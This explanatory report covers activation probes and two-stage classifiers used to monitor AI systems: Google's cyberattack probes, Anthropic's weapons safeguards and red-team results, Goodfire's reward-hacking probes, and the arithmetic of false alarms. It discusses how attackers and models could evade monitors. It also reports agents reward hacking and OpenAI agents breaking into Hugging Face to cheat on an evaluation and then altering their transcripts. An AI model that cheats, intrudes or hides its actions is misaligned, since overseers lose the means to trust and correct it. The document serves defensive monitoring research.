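Keeping monitors out of training doesn't guarantee that they will still work afterward. In the toxicity experiments, detection fell most after preference training with the text classifier, which used no probe. Developers should therefore compare a model trained with a probe to one trained on outputs alone. The comparison would have to cover a behavior such as deception, where outputs reveal too little, and developers would need an independent way to know when the model deceives. They would then test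 several kinds of monitor, none of them used in training, on deceptive responses that each model wrote itself. The experiments so far used models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, so the comparison would also need larger models. It would need longer training too, because probes that still work after a short run might fail after a longer one.

Suppose a model trained on outputs deceives in 10% of its responses, and a held-out monitor misses 20% of those. A second model, trained with a probe, deceives in only 2% of its responses, but the monitor misses 90% of those. The rate of undetected successes, the measure used earlier, is then about the same for both models, at 2% and 1.8% of responses. But the monitor catches deception in 8% of the first model's responses and only 0.2% of the second's, so the second model's developer has far less evidence that anything is wrong.

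## How activation monitors fare in deployed systems

Most activation monitors now in use are meant to detect misuse by users rather than misbehavior by the model itself. Their developers don't expect them to stop every attack. Google has deployed probes in Gemini even though Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did little to stop adaptive attacks.

The argument for deploying a monitor that can be beaten is that real attackers have fewer advantages than those in research papers. Researchers often give the attacker a detector's parameters, but a customer of a commercial model usually sees only whether it answered. Each attempt takes time, and the attacker may lose an account. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks that had worked against an earlier generation of Anthropic's safeguards. Claude Opus 4 normally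 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. They were worried by the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Activation monitors can also be combined with other safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

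### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, someone who asks how hackers got into Equifax in 2017 may be studying security. The probes read activations from one layer, halfway through the model. When choosing alarm thresholds, the team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

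The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, and the older designs failed on long ones. The long test prompts combined a short harmful request with code, up to about a million tokens in all. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over so many.

An attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. In its simplest form, it computes

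Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

where sⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is the weight the probe gives it. It still missed 88% of the long attacks. Suppose that ten telling tokens each get 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, those ten have 91% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they have about 1%.

Taking the highest score instead of an average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighboring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The length of the prompt then doesn't dilute the signal, and a single odd token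 is less likely to set off an alarm.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless short prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Attention probe, highest scores instead of average | 0% | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
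| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Training on long prompts worked too, but it took 22 times the resources. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also found probes that use the highest scores.

No monitor was best at everything. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In adaptive red-teaming, the probe missed 42% of attacks, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

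Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decided alone when its score was very high or very low, and passed uncertain cases to Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, that saving implies that Flash read only around 2% of the traffic. Errors were lowest when Flash read about 8%. Sending it more made the results worse, presumably because it overruled correct decisions by the probe. The margins of error are wide, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

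### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues designed a similar system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer while the model writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the prompt and the response so far. The system then combines their scores:

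final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe has to score a response before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those paragraphs as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position t in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the probe's smoothed score there. A position with a score of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the harmless beginning hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts the most weight on the probe's worst error, the position with the highest score. That suits a system that cuts off the response after a single alarm.

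In a one-month trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single classifier on every exchange. On stored jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

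Anthropic paid outside testers to look for weaknesses in this system and three others. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation relative to first system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
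| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 28% |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

Testers found the single vulnerability in the last row in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, and none found an attack that got all eight questions answered. The vulnerability rate is the lowest of the four, but the numbers are small. If the system with the probe were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage system without one, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would see one or none about half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the first system, we would see one or none about 12% of the time. Both probabilities treat attempts as independent, which they are not, since testers build on their own earlier work. The results show that a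 probe can make a good system much cheaper to run without obviously weakening it, but not that the probe made the system stronger.

Paid testers may also miss attacks that others find. Experts outside the program found universal attacks on the two-stage system that had no probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Neither company's results settle whether robustness hides attacks from monitors, because neither team compared more and less robust versions of the same model. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the strength of a guarded system depends mainly on its classifiers, not on the model behind them. This supports the view that an attacker's success depends more on the monitor than on the model's robustness.

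The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that both systems address misuse, so neither deals with a model that learns to evade probes during reinforcement learning.

### Monitors for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which models do without any attacker. Goodfire sells monitors of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

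To find a direction for the probe, the researchers used simple synthetic examples of computer code and a method called difference in means:

w = μ_hack − μ_honest

Here μ_hack is the average activation on examples of reward hacking, and μ_honest is the average on examples without it. A search of ordinary internet text then found the passages that produced the strongest response along this direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another was about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to represent something like cheating or gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the training examples.

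However, those passages only describe cheating. A monitor has to distinguish an agent that cheats from one that reads about cheating or reports it, and strong responses to descriptions could cause false alarms.

Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Its count includes copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, which are much milder than breaking into a server to steal the answers. According to Goodfire, the probes also caught hacks that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and they worked on data quite unlike the synthetic examples. Any second monitor will catch something new if its threshold is low enough, so these extra catches are valuable only if they add few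 false alarms.

The company suggests using the alarms to pause a run or to find broken tasks that reward cheating, so developers can fix them before training continues. This keeps the probe's score out of the reward, so the model has less opportunity to learn to evade the probe.

### From a score to an alarm

A monitor that separates attacks from harmless requests very well can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and that its monitor has 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

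πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

A false-alarm rate below 0.01% is hard even to verify. By the rule Gao uses, verifying it with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent harmless cases. A company with millions of users can collect that many chat requests, but it may have far fewer examples of a new kind of agent doing week-long tasks.

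Large providers use two stages largely for this reason. If a second monitor confirms 90% of the true alarms in the example but only 1% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. But if the second monitor tends to flag the same harmless requests as the first and confirms 20% of the false alarms, about 2,000 false alarms remain. So a probe and a text classifier that make different mistakes work better together than two similar classifiers. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues report, their system would pass 55,000 of a million exchanges to the second stage and refuse 500, so it could wrongly refuse at most 500.

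If adversarial training made most of the remaining attacks look normal, and recall fell from 90% to 10%, the total number of alarms in the same example would fall only from about 10,090 to 10,010. Nobody would notice a change that small, so the provider has to test the monitor regularly with attacks known to work on the current model.

Base rates matter much less for common behavior. If half of an agent's attempts involve reward hacking, about 99% of the alarms from a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate are correct.

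Gao's tests also found other problems in turning a monitor's score into a usable alarm. In the test where a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the unsafe cases, two other monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but their actual false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 18.7% rate, because a rate at least that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled the ones used to set the threshold. False alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. At the stricter setting, a text-only monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack.

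A separate test with a browser-using agent had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a perfect false-positive rate would be misleading.

Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can be a mistake. Gao tried training a refusal-predicting monitor with a focus on low false-positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made recall worse.

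Activations can still help raise alarms. On a test set of high-stakes requests, a simple text-based monitor had a recall of 38% at the 5% setting, and adding activations raised it to 64%. Gao notes that activations contain no information about a case beyond what the text and the model reading it already imply. Their advantage is practical, because the model has already extracted the relevant information.

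### When the model itself is the threat

Misuse monitors are built on the assumption that the danger comes from the user. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) points to recent incidents, including one during UK AISI's own testing, in which AI agents did not behave as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from evidence such as an AI system's actions and outputs, what the system is doing and whether they intended it. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

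The deployers' argument depends on the attacker not knowing the monitor, which may not be true of a capable model. An outside attacker usually has no access to the monitor and can influence activations only by choosing what to write, whereas a model produces the activations itself. It may have learned from published research how probes work, and some models can partly control their activations when asked. But a model can know how probes work in general without knowing which direction a particular probe reads. It also doesn't normally see its own probe scores, so it can't keep adjusting its activations until the monitor stops flagging them.

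Training that rewards low monitor scores can make up for that ignorance by producing evasion that the model never planned. The hours that human testers needed to find an attack are weak evidence of how many training steps this would take. Applying Anthropic's red-teaming results to a misaligned model would therefore be a guess.

Some evidence already suggests that models may try to interfere with monitoring. Goodfire describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Models involved tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done. The incident shows why a developer would want a monitor that an agent can't edit, though it doesn't show that the models could have hidden their activations.

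A model's own misbehavior is also less varied than the attacks of outsiders. A monitor with 90% recall against thousands of different attackers misses about one attack in ten. If a model misbehaves in one consistent way, the same monitor might catch nearly every incident or nearly none, and any blind spot would apply to every copy of the model. A developer can't predict which will happen from an average over many kinds of attack.

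The engineering lessons carry over better. Averaging should dilute a single harmful action in a long agent run much as it dilutes a short request in a million tokens of code. The base-rate arithmetic doesn't depend on who causes the harm. Passing only doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more compute should still save compute, provided the probe scores the model's misbehavior high enough to count as at least doubtful.

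This is uncertain because developers have few real examples of serious misbehavior, such as sabotage, on which to train or test a probe. Goodfire's synthetic examples can help fill the gap for reward hacking, which is common enough for researchers to check the results. For rare behavior, developers have to assume that synthetic examples produce activations like the real ones.

Experts disagree about how long activations will remain readable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, found them divided over whether future models will reason in concepts that people don't share. It calls methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to replace other forms of oversight that may weaken. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* likewise says that people can interpret the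 internal representations of today's models, but that this may not last. A probe can work without anyone understanding every concept in a model, but someone still has to label the examples used to train it. If people can't recognize a new kind of misbehavior, they can't train a probe to detect it, and an anomaly detector could only flag that something unusual had happened.
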